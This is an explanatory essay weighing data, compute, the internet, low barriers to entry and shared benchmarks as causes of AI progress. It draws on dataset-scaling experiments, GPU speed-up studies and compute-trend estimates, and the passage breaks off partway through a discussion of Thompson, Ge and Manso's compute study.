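# Data, computing power, the internet, low barriers to entry and shared tests as causes of progress in AI

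## The explanation and what would count as evidence for it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that get better at a task by working through examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The idea dates from the mid-20th century, but progress was mostly slow until about 2010, when it sped up. Within about a decade, programs could label photographs, transcribe speech, translate between languages and predict the folded shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs could.

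A common explanation for progress in AI is that five changes combined to produce it. Datasets grew larger. Processors grew faster and cheaper. The internet let researchers share papers, data and programs worldwide at almost no cost. Barriers to entry fell, so a newcomer with free software could train a simple model without long preparation. And research communities began scoring their methods on the same tests, so everyone could see which method did better.

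Versions of this list vary in length. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) describes a "perfect storm" of massive data, scalable computer systems and broad access to both. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) lists cheap data from the internet and phone cameras, affordable computing, programming languages that beginners can learn quickly, and low-cost labour to label the data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits data, graphics chips and ready-made software. These are background passages that list what was present when progress sped up, without showing that those factors caused it.

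### Learning systems, training and testing

Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, reduces the subject to "prediction from examples, and that's it". A program takes an input, such as a photograph, and predicts an output that someone wants to know, such as what is in the photograph.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early learning machine, the Perceptron, in 1957. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how it worked. The machine read an image through 400 light sensors arranged in a grid of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each pixel's value by an adjustable number and added up the results. If the total was positive, it put the image in one class; otherwise, it put it in the other. After each mistake, it adjusted the numbers slightly. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. The model is the rule they define, and training is the process of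 adjusting them. A neural network arranges many such units in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights for anyone to download and run.

A model that had only memorised its examples would make no mistakes on them and be useless on anything else. So researchers split the data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to score it. The usual score is the error rate, the fraction of test examples the model gets wrong. Generalisation means success on examples the model has not seen.

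A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule, used to compare methods. The best known is ImageNet, whose yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017 on roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by benchmark score. In shared evaluation, also called the common task framework, a whole community scores its methods on the same benchmarks.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many multiplications at once.

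### Three yardsticks for progress

Researchers usually measure progress by benchmark scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as the field's "iron rule" that researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best existing score. Hardt, in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports that the ranking of image models on one dataset mostly holds on others, while their absolute scores do not. A benchmark result is therefore better evidence that one method beats another than of how accurate either will be on other data.

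Another measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how much training compute a method needs to reach a given score. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, yet it outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks.

The least precise measure of progress is the appearance of new abilities, which can be sudden. Bengio and colleagues note that language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew.

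The choice of measure affects which causes of progress look important. Benchmark scores tend to favor compute because a bigger computing budget can raise them. Measuring efficiency removes the effect of training compute, so the remaining gains reflect mostly ideas. Shared tests are hard to assess as a cause because they supply the scores people use to judge whether the tests helped. A field without common tests might advance just as fast but have no common scores to show it.

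### Rival accounts

Bengio and colleagues write that compute, algorithmic advances and data drive progress at the frontier. This is the shortest list of causes in wide use. It omits researchers' habits and institutions, which is perhaps reasonable in a chapter meant to forecast capabilities to 2030.

Hardt and Recht keep data and compute and add benchmarks and publicly available code. They describe these as "widely regarded" as the central drivers, then ask whether they are the only ingredients. They themselves think benchmarks supplied data and also gave researchers a way to compare results, share ideas and organise themselves.

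Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that compute matters most. He says researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build in human knowledge of the subject, but general methods that could use more computation eventually worked better. He attributes this ultimately to the falling price of computation. The essay is advice about which methods to pursue over decades, so it bears only indirectly on why progress in AI sped up around 2010.

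In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) treats the growth of computing as background and credits three practices for progress: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on public challenges. He uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for what results when all three are available together with almost no effort. In a reply, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, Gelman (2024) notes that people usually credit new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing, while Donoho emphasizes the "social or organizational context".

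Some of this disagreement arises because the accounts explain progress at different levels. The five-factor explanation does not list ideas as a cause, but the internet, low barriers to entry and shared tests are supposed to make good ideas arrive and spread sooner. On that reading, the "algorithmic advances" of the three-input account are partly a product of the conditions Donoho describes, and both accounts could be right. Sutton and Donoho do conflict, because Sutton thinks much of the cleverness researchers put into their systems was wasted effort.

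Other possible causes are on nobody's short list. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, call cheap compute and data the "reductive answer" and describe mistaken beliefs that also held deep learning back. Researchers thought that networks with many layers were too hard to train, and that very large models were bound to memorise instead of generalising. If correcting these beliefs caused much of the progress, all five factors deserve somewhat less credit, unless they helped to correct them.

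### Three causal questions

"Processing power caused the progress" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

It can mean that the progress would not have happened without processing power. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Leech and colleagues quote, makes a claim of this kind when she says that on ordinary processors "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers". But showing that something was necessary does little to explain the progress, since electricity was necessary too and nobody lists it as a cause.

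It can also mean that more processing power would have brought more progress. Researchers often estimate how much more with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. The error typically falls as a power of the resource, and Donoho complains that the exponent is close to zero. As an illustration, if error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error. A field could therefore depend entirely on compute and still gain little from the next increase. The gain from more compute also depends on the other inputs when they are complements, meaning that each adds more when there is more of the other. For example, extra data does little for a team that lacks the compute to train on it.

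The claim can instead be that the factor changed which method won. Hooker argues that neural networks won a "hardware lottery" because companies spent billions developing GPUs for realistic 3D graphics, and the chips happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Recht makes a similar claim about shared evaluation, that people now use neural networks rather than another method because of the ImageNet contest. Both claims could be true even if the field would have progressed just as fast with another method.

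Donoho attributes the speed of progress to sharing practices and thinks the choice of method was partly accidental. If deep learning had not taken off in 2012, he thinks, other methods would have improved in much the same way under the same practices; "the script would be the same", with a different cast. Without those practices, he says, progress would have been much slower. Gelman, who is slightly less enthusiastic, agrees that sharing helped the development of algorithms but adds that it also spread ideas "that would have been developed anyway".

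### Inputs to a model and conditions on researchers

Data and compute are direct inputs to a model. Data can be counted in examples and compute in FLOP, and anyone with the budget can train the same model twice, with half the data the second time, and compare the error rates.

The effects of the internet, low barriers to entry and shared tests are hard to measure because they reach models only through people. There is no natural unit for how open a field is. The effects may also take years to appear, since a student who entered the field because the software was free may not write an important paper until much later. And there is only one worldwide research community, so nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without leaderboards.

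The conditions also change the inputs. Leech and colleagues note that the internet greatly reduced the cost of collecting and labelling data for tasks such as image recognition, so the resulting gain could be credited to larger datasets or to the internet. ImageNet raises the same difficulty because it is both a large training set and a shared test. An estimate that credits only the most direct input will miss whatever the conditions contributed to that input. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of the conditions' effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was large.

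### Kinds of evidence

A reasonable ranking of evidence for causal claims, from strongest to weakest, is randomised experiments, natural experiments, ablations, trends that move together, and the testimony of participants. This is only a rule of thumb, because a careful ablation can be stronger evidence than a natural experiment with a bad comparison group.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the factor. A funder might draw lots to give some research groups extra computing time and then compare what all the groups produce. Since the groups differ only by luck, a large enough difference in what they produce is probably the effect of the computing time. Even this experiment would understate the effect in an open field, because the groups without extra time would also benefit from reading what the others publish, which would shrink the measured difference.

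A natural experiment relies on an outside event that changed a factor for some people and not for others. Suppose that a new cable connected one university to the internet years before a similar university was connected. Comparing their later output would help show the internet's effect, provided that the first university didn't get the cable because it was already doing better. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether that condition holds. Hardt and Recht say more generally that all causal conclusions rest on judgements about the problem that no one can verify from data.

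An ablation removes or changes one component of a system and measures what is lost. It is a true experiment on that one model, because everything else stays the same and others can repeat it. An ablation may show that a particular network fails without GPUs, but it starts with a network somebody had already thought of, and it doesn't test what people would have done if the chips had never come. They might have found a design that needed less computing power, backed another method, or given up.

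Arora and Zhang, whom Leech and colleagues cite, needed only 1,032 bits to write down a complete recipe for training an ImageNet model with 95% accuracy, assuming the reader already knew the best practices of 2011. That is about as much information as 129 characters of plain text, so the new ingredients were few and could be described briefly. But the recipe doesn't show how long a community with slower communication or no common test would have taken to find them.

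Outsiders often cannot run ablations on recent commercial models. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, points out that they can learn only a limited amount even from an open-weight model when they don't know what data it was trained on.

Trends are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to misread. By the estimates that Bengio and colleagues collect, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5 times a year, training datasets about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times. Progress rose alongside all of them. Now suppose that some index of ability climbs by 0.7 points a year, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds *a* points and each tenfold increase in data adds *b*. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and 2.5-fold growth about 0.4, so the trend establishes only that

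0.7*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.7.

Compute alone fits perfectly (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), as does data alone (*a* = 0, *b* = 1.75) and every mixture on the line between them. More years of steady growth add no information, because each year repeats the same equation. Separating the effects of compute and data would require a period in which one changed and the other didn't.

Progress in AI can also cause growth in inputs. According to Leech and colleagues, the 2010–2012 breakthrough in computer vision attracted a wave of researchers and capital around 2016.

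Much of the case for the conditions rests on testimony. Donoho offers himself as a "witness" with almost 50 years in data-driven computing. He also reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that sharing code and data had been crucial to recent advances. People who were there know things that no dataset records, such as why they dropped one method for another. But they couldn't observe how the field would have developed under other conditions, and some had a stake in the explanation. Meta, for example, was releasing its own models when LeCun testified. Hardt has no doubt that benchmarks worked, but calls the fact "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". Recht thinks that open data, rerunnable code and competitive testing are why machine learning has thrived, but complains that many people around the field would rather develop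 more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well.

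## Larger datasets

Data is easy to experiment with, and researchers have been varying the amount used to train models for more than twenty years. In nearly all of these experiments, more examples lowered the error, though often by less than enthusiasts for "big data" might expect. Several of the newest experiments keep the number of examples fixed and vary which ones the model gets.

### Why more examples reduce error

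In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied programs that choose between words people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, describes the simplest of these programs, which counts how often each word occurs between a given pair of neighbours in the training text. In a new sentence, the program picks the word with the higher count. If it has no record of the pair, it uses the previous word alone, then the next word alone, and finally picks whichever word is more common overall.

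More text supplies word pairs that were missing and makes the counts for rare pairs more reliable. Common pairs appear early, so the first million words help a lot and later text mostly repeats those pairs. Rare words need far more text. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply to Banko and Brill, reports that the estimated frequencies of some words had still not settled after a billion words.

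Researchers summarise this pattern in a learning curve:

error ≈ *a* + *b*·*n*^(−β)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* is the error that no amount of data will remove, *b* sets the scale, and β sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. If *a* is 5%, β is 0.3 and the error at a million examples is 25%, more data can remove at most 20 percentage points. Since 10^(−0.3) is about a half, the error falls to about 15% at ten million examples, 10% at a hundred million and 7.5% at a billion. Each tenfold increase in data removes about half as many points as the one before. If β is 0.1, the first tenfold increase lowers the error only to about 21%, and halving the removable part takes 1,024 times the data. Fuller versions of the formula add a term for the size of the model.

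The floor *a* depends on the method. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them the sentence contained a helpful word that the program had no record of, so more text might have fixed the mistake. In 42% the nearby words simply did not settle the question, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your king" is also good English. A program that looks only at nearby words will keep making that mistake however much it reads. (The last 1% were errors in the test text.)

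### Where the examples came from

Storage used to limit the size of datasets. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes TIMIT, a speech dataset from 1988 that held about five hours of recordings and came on a CD-ROM. The film ratings that Netflix released for a contest in 2006 took up about 650 megabytes, just small enough to fit on a CD-ROM. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a text collection of eight terabytes, which would fill about 12,000 CD-ROMs.

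Meanwhile, people were filling the web with text and pictures. Banko and Brill cite estimates of more than 500 billion readily accessible words in 2001. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr held more than 3 billion pictures. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save copies. One crawling project, Common Crawl, has an archive that goes back to 2008, and many of the datasets for today's language models start from that archive.

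Most of this material came without labels, which doesn't matter for tasks where the text itself contains the answer. Any well-edited sentence shows the right choice between "then" and "than", for example, and a language model learns to predict the next word from the text alone. Other tasks, such as marking parts of speech, need people to label the data. Banko and Brill estimated the cost of doing this for a billion words. If a person checked each machine-made tag, taking five seconds to confirm it or fifteen to correct it, the job would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might reduce the cost to $200,000, on fairly hopeful assumptions.

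### The construction of ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) solved the same problem for photographs in *ImageNet*, using search engines and paid workers. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a tree, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". They planned to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of WordNet's around 80,000 noun categories, some 50 million in all.

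The team sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only around 10% of search results matched the category.

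People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small paid tasks, then voted on whether each candidate picture showed the object. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample, and the team used these votes to estimate, for each category, how likely a given result was to be right. If two people voted yes and nobody voted no, a picture was 97% likely to show a cat but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. A separate group checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct. At publication, ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, about 100 times as many images as the small labelled datasets that most vision researchers were using.

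Most of the cost was labour. *Datasets* puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries over several years. An early plan was to collect 400 million images and check each one three times. That would have required 1.2 billion judgements, or 19 years of nonstop work for one person making two a second. At the $10 an hour that Banko and Brill assumed for their own task, it would have cost about $1.7 million. The finished database had only about 14 million images, and the yearly contest used 1.2 million of them.

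### Experiments that varied the amount of data

Banko and Brill trained several learning programs to choose between commonly confused words, using increasingly large samples from a billion-word collection. The collection was about a thousand times larger than any previously used for the task. They tested every version on the same million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training text and was still rising at a billion words. The worst program trained on about 20 million words was more accurate than the best program trained on one million.

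A thousand times more text cut the error from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". If the floor *a* were zero, β would be about 0.16 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, so each tenfold increase in text would remove roughly 31% and 19% of the error. Two points can't determine a curve with three unknowns, but the modest gains from each tenfold increase added up to a large one over a thousandfold increase.

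Banko and Brill also found that the ranking of methods changed with the amount of data. The simple counting program was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers who compare methods on one small, fixed dataset may therefore pick the wrong method. Banko and Brill complained that their field had relied on such comparisons for years while the text available online multiplied.

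In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment on neural networks for vision. They used a private Google collection of 300 million images, which an algorithm had labelled using web pages and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained the same 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding objects in photographs. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images.

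The gain was small in absolute terms. On a standard object-finding test scored out of 100, the network first trained on the contest's 1.2 million images scored 34.3, and the one first trained on 300 million images, 250 times as many, scored 36.7. Sun and colleagues think this understates the value of data, because they had no time to tune the training for such a large set. One run took two months on 50 GPUs.

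The experiment also changed data and compute together. Each network went through its images four times, so the one with 300 million images took 30 times as many training steps as the one with 10 million. On a validation set, the network trained on 300 million images scored 35.0 after 12 million steps and 36.8 after 36 million, while the network trained on the contest images had reached 34.5 after 5 million. The steps clearly mattered, since more than three quarters of the advantage appeared in the last two thirds of the training. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images. A network with 152 layers gained about 3 points, while one with 50 layers gained 1.9. One would expect these results if data and compute are complements.

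Google researchers later repeated the comparison with 3 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that the larger set gave a better model with no other increase in scale, even before training had gone through the smaller set's 300 million images once. The paper concludes that memorising the smaller set was not the only problem. The result also implies that the larger set's images or labels were better in some way. During a first pass every image is new to the model whichever set it comes from, so the larger set could not yet have helped by supplying more distinct images.

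### Quality and filtering

Both of the older experiments are now dated. Neural networks have replaced programs like Banko and Brill's, and the largest models train mostly on unlabelled text. Developers of those models spend much of their effort deciding what to leave out of the training data.

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, a collection of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It draws on 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books and research papers. Before training, they removed non-English text, badly scanned pages, toxic passages and boilerplate. They counted two documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-word sequences matched, and kept only one. They then trained a small model on each large source to see which sources were useful, and changed the mix accordingly. Pooling everything would have given a lot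 of weight to patents, which were the second-largest source but read little like ordinary English. The team instead repeated good sources up to six times.

Researchers compared the Common Pile with other datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, differences in their scores came mainly from what the text contained. The Common Pile model beat models trained on three other openly licensed collections, one of them almost the same total size as the Common Pile, on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of ordinary web pages, did best on most benchmarks. The exceptions were tests of scientific and academic knowledge, where the Common Pile model did best, probably because its dataset has so many research papers.

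### Taking data away

Since mid-2023 many website owners have asked crawlers to stay out using robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may collect which pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a model loses if its developer respects these requests. They removed every site that refused crawling as of January 2025 from a large set of educational web pages, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. Then they trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full set and another on the reduced set.

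On ten benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full set averaged 42.5 and the model trained on the reduced set averaged 42.8. The second model's higher average comes from a single benchmark, and without it the first model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Removing another 1,158 news publishers also made almost no difference, perhaps because other sites republish news articles.

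The losses were in narrower areas. The model trained on the reduced set was worse at recalling facts that usually appear in tables and lists, worse at rejecting false statements written to mislead it, and slightly worse at recalling the contents of *New York Times* articles. The loss was clearest in medicine. When Fan and colleagues restored the missing medical pages for the last stage of a longer training run, scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test of biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a broader test of health and science facts.

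However, both of the main models were trained on 100 billion tokens. The experiment shows that a model can do without those sites when there is plenty of other text to replace them. Fan and colleagues did not test the case of a developer who already uses all the available text and would lose 8% of it with nothing to replace it.

The Common Pile is far more restrictive. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of it and compared the model with earlier ones of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama. The new model beat them on more than half the benchmarks and did especially well at programming, but it lagged on two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. Openly licensed text contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which seem to help models do well on HellaSwag. The comparison probably overstates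 the quality of the data a little, since the rival models dated from 2023 and the new one benefited from later training methods. The common-sense gap remained in the stricter comparison of identical small models.

The open collection's main weakness is its small size. To train on two trillion tokens, the team had to go through the same mixture twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times. The resulting model was still competitive with Llama 2. But Qwen3, a recent model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat the team's model on most benchmarks. Alibaba may also have used better methods, so the extra text may not explain the whole gap.

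### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross made a much bolder claim for data in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016. He took six of "the most publicized AI advances" of the previous thirty years and asked how old the algorithm and dataset behind each were.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
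| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | under 1 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets less than three. He suggests that good algorithms are often published long before the right data exists, and that building datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

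This pattern is interesting but weak evidence, because Wissner-Gross counts only successes, so the list could not include a large dataset that led nowhere. Sun and colleagues mention one example, an earlier attempt to train on 100 million Flickr images, where performance on finding objects levelled off. They blame small networks and noisy labels. A fair test would start from a list of large datasets and count how many led to a breakthrough within, say, three years.

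He also dates algorithms and datasets differently. He dates each algorithm from a distant ancestor, and says that in five of the six cases the winning system used "a variant" of it, but he dates each dataset from a recent version. Watson's sources included Wikipedia, which was already ten years old, but he counts from the last update. GoogLeNet's network design was new in 2014, so its algorithm would have had no lag if he had dated it the way he dates datasets. Teams also often collect data because they are about to attempt something, as Google did for translation, which guarantees a short gap whatever the bottleneck was. The table doesn't include processors. The essay may still be right that researchers undervalue datasets, but the sixfold difference in lag doesn't show by how much.

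### The supply of text

At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues estimate, a developer who used 36 trillion tokens one year would want more than 500 trillion three years later. The amount people write does not grow fifteenfold in three years. Even if an estimate of the usable text is ten times too low, the predicted date of exhaustion is only two and a half years too early. The refusals that Fan and colleagues studied further reduce the text that developers are permitted to use.

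Developers can train on good text more than once, as the Common Pile experiment did with some success, but the sixteenth pass presumably adds much less than the first. They can also have models produce new text or labels. Kandpal and colleagues avoided such synthetic text because its legal status is unclear, so their results don't show whether it works.

Banko and Brill tested an early version of the idea by training ten classifiers on a million words, having them label the remaining text, and keeping only the cases where all ten agreed. On "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as they added machine-labelled text up to 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. Without the rule that all ten must agree, accuracy on "among" and "between" ended at 53%, barely better than chance. Yet Sun and colleagues also used machine-made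 labels, a fifth of them wrong, and those helped, probably because Google's labels drew on information from outside the model, namely web pages and users' clicks. These old experiments on small problems are only weak evidence about modern synthetic text, but they suggest that it will work best where something other than the model can check it.

Reinforcement learning provides such a check. The model tries something, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task and its scoring program together form an environment. Wissner-Gross calls his Atari example a dataset, but it is an environment, because the player learned from the games' own scores. A model can keep making new attempts in an environment indefinitely. Environments suit mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. They seem less able to replace the medical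 pages in Fan and colleagues' experiment, since a model cannot discover the result of a drug trial by practising.

### How strong the case is

The evidence that more data lowers a fixed method's error is about as good as evidence in this field gets. Researchers have varied the amount of data directly, for different tasks and different kinds of program, and the curves relating error to data look alike. The results also give some support to the idea that the amount of data affects which method performs best, since Banko and Brill's ranking of methods changed as the amount of training text grew.

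The case that growing datasets set the pace of the whole field is much weaker. Sun and colleagues point out that the largest image training sets in common use stayed at about a million images for five years after the 2012 contest, while GPUs got faster and networks got deeper. Image recognition kept improving during those years. ImageNet may well have been necessary for that progress, but growth in the data can't have caused it.

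## Faster and cheaper processors

Processors got faster in the five years after 2012, while image training sets barely grew, so processors are a natural candidate to explain the progress in image recognition. But compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which means a dollar buys nearly 60 times as much after ten years. Machine learning advanced slowly for most of that period, so anyone who credits cheaper processors has to explain why they began to matter so much around 2010. The usual explanation is the graphics processor.

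### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

A neural-network layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications of inputs by weights for each example, and none depends on the result of another. Training programs usually process a batch of examples at once, so one step may involve hundreds of millions of independent multiplications.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few fast cores and uses much of its circuitry to store recently used data and manage complicated instructions. A GPU has many simpler cores and uses more of its circuitry for arithmetic. Its cores mostly carry out the same instruction on different numbers, as when calculating the colours of the pixels in a game. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a desktop graphics card with 240 cores.

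Copying data to and from the graphics card took far longer than doing the arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic was only 0.5% and copying was the rest. The researchers therefore kept the network's weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large chunks.

GPUs were also hard to program. Until 2007, researchers had to rewrite their problems as a series of drawing operations, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a general-purpose language for its GPUs that resembles the common language C.

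### The early speed-ups

Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. They compared a GPU with a two-core CPU, using well-optimised software for both. The GPU was 12 to 72 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. The GPU also cut the training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. In the earlier papers they found, deep belief networks had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

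Cireşan and colleagues used the time saved by a faster processor to train much larger networks on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The best methods on MNIST had become complicated, but the team went back to plain networks and backpropagation, a training algorithm from the 1970s and 1980s that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Their GPU ran the algorithm 40 times faster than a CPU.

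| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The five-layer network beat the previous record of 0.39%. Training it on a CPU would have taken about six months, which helps explain why nobody had tried. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

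This experiment is limited evidence for that claim. The network misread only four fewer digits out of 10,000 than the previous record holder, which could be luck. The GPU also supplied extra data, in a sense, because the program distorted every training image again before each pass, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. The design mattered too, since the nine-layer network took nearly as long to train as the best one but did worse than the four-layer network. The group's follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reports a speed-up of more than 50 times and better results than any earlier published method, this time from combining several networks.

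### Larger runs and more experiments

Faster processors allow larger training runs and let researchers try more ideas. The smallest network in the table took about a day to train on the GPU and would have taken 39 days on a CPU, so a researcher could make about seven attempts a week instead of nine a year. If good methods come from trial and error, some of the progress that people credit to ideas is due to computing power.

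Nearly all the published evidence is about larger training runs, although most spending on compute goes to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on the final training of released models with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final training accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest of the spending included trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Denain and Wu's figures don't show how much the experiments contributed to progress.

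An account by the language-model researcher Stephen Merity suggests that quick experiments can be more useful than large ones. In *The compute and data moats are dead* (2018), written under the name Smerity, he describes spending months trying to match a rival result that had used a great many GPUs. He worked his way up to 40 GPUs, but getting them to work together slowed his thinking. He gave up and decided to improve a tutorial program instead, allowing himself only changes that ran fast. To his surprise, the program beat all previous work within hours on a single modest GPU.

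### How fast training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and divided their history into three eras.

| Era | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
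| 2015–2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

Until 2010, training compute grew at about the same rate as compute per dollar, which suggests that researchers were spending roughly the same amount on each model. After 2010, training compute grew much faster. In late 2015, large companies began training models with about 100 times as much compute as other models, starting with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

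The third era is the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which models counted as large-scale and justified the choice statistically afterwards. They say that the slower growth in this group may be noise. Earlier estimates of the doubling time, based on fewer systems, ranged from 3.4 months for 2012–2018 to more than two years for 2018–2020.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has recently grown about fivefold a year. The research organisation Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2018 to faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training runs (1.53 times). These rates multiply to 3.6, below Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2, because some models lack one or more of the figures. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, more chips for about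 40% and longer runs for about a third. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes no economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027.

Faster and cheaper processors explain only part of the growth in computing power. *From AGI to ASI* reports that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, while compute per dollar grew 1.5 times a year. By those figures, falling prices account for roughly 30% of the growth in compute, and companies choosing to spend more accounts for the other 70%. Their reasons for spending more therefore matter a great deal in explaining what caused progress in AI.

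### Compute's share of progress in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, made one of the more ambitious attempts to measure what compute contributes. They collected records of performance and computing power for chess programs, Go programs, weather forecasts, predictions of protein structure and oil exploration. For each field they fitted the line

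performance = *a* + *b*·log₁₀(*C*)

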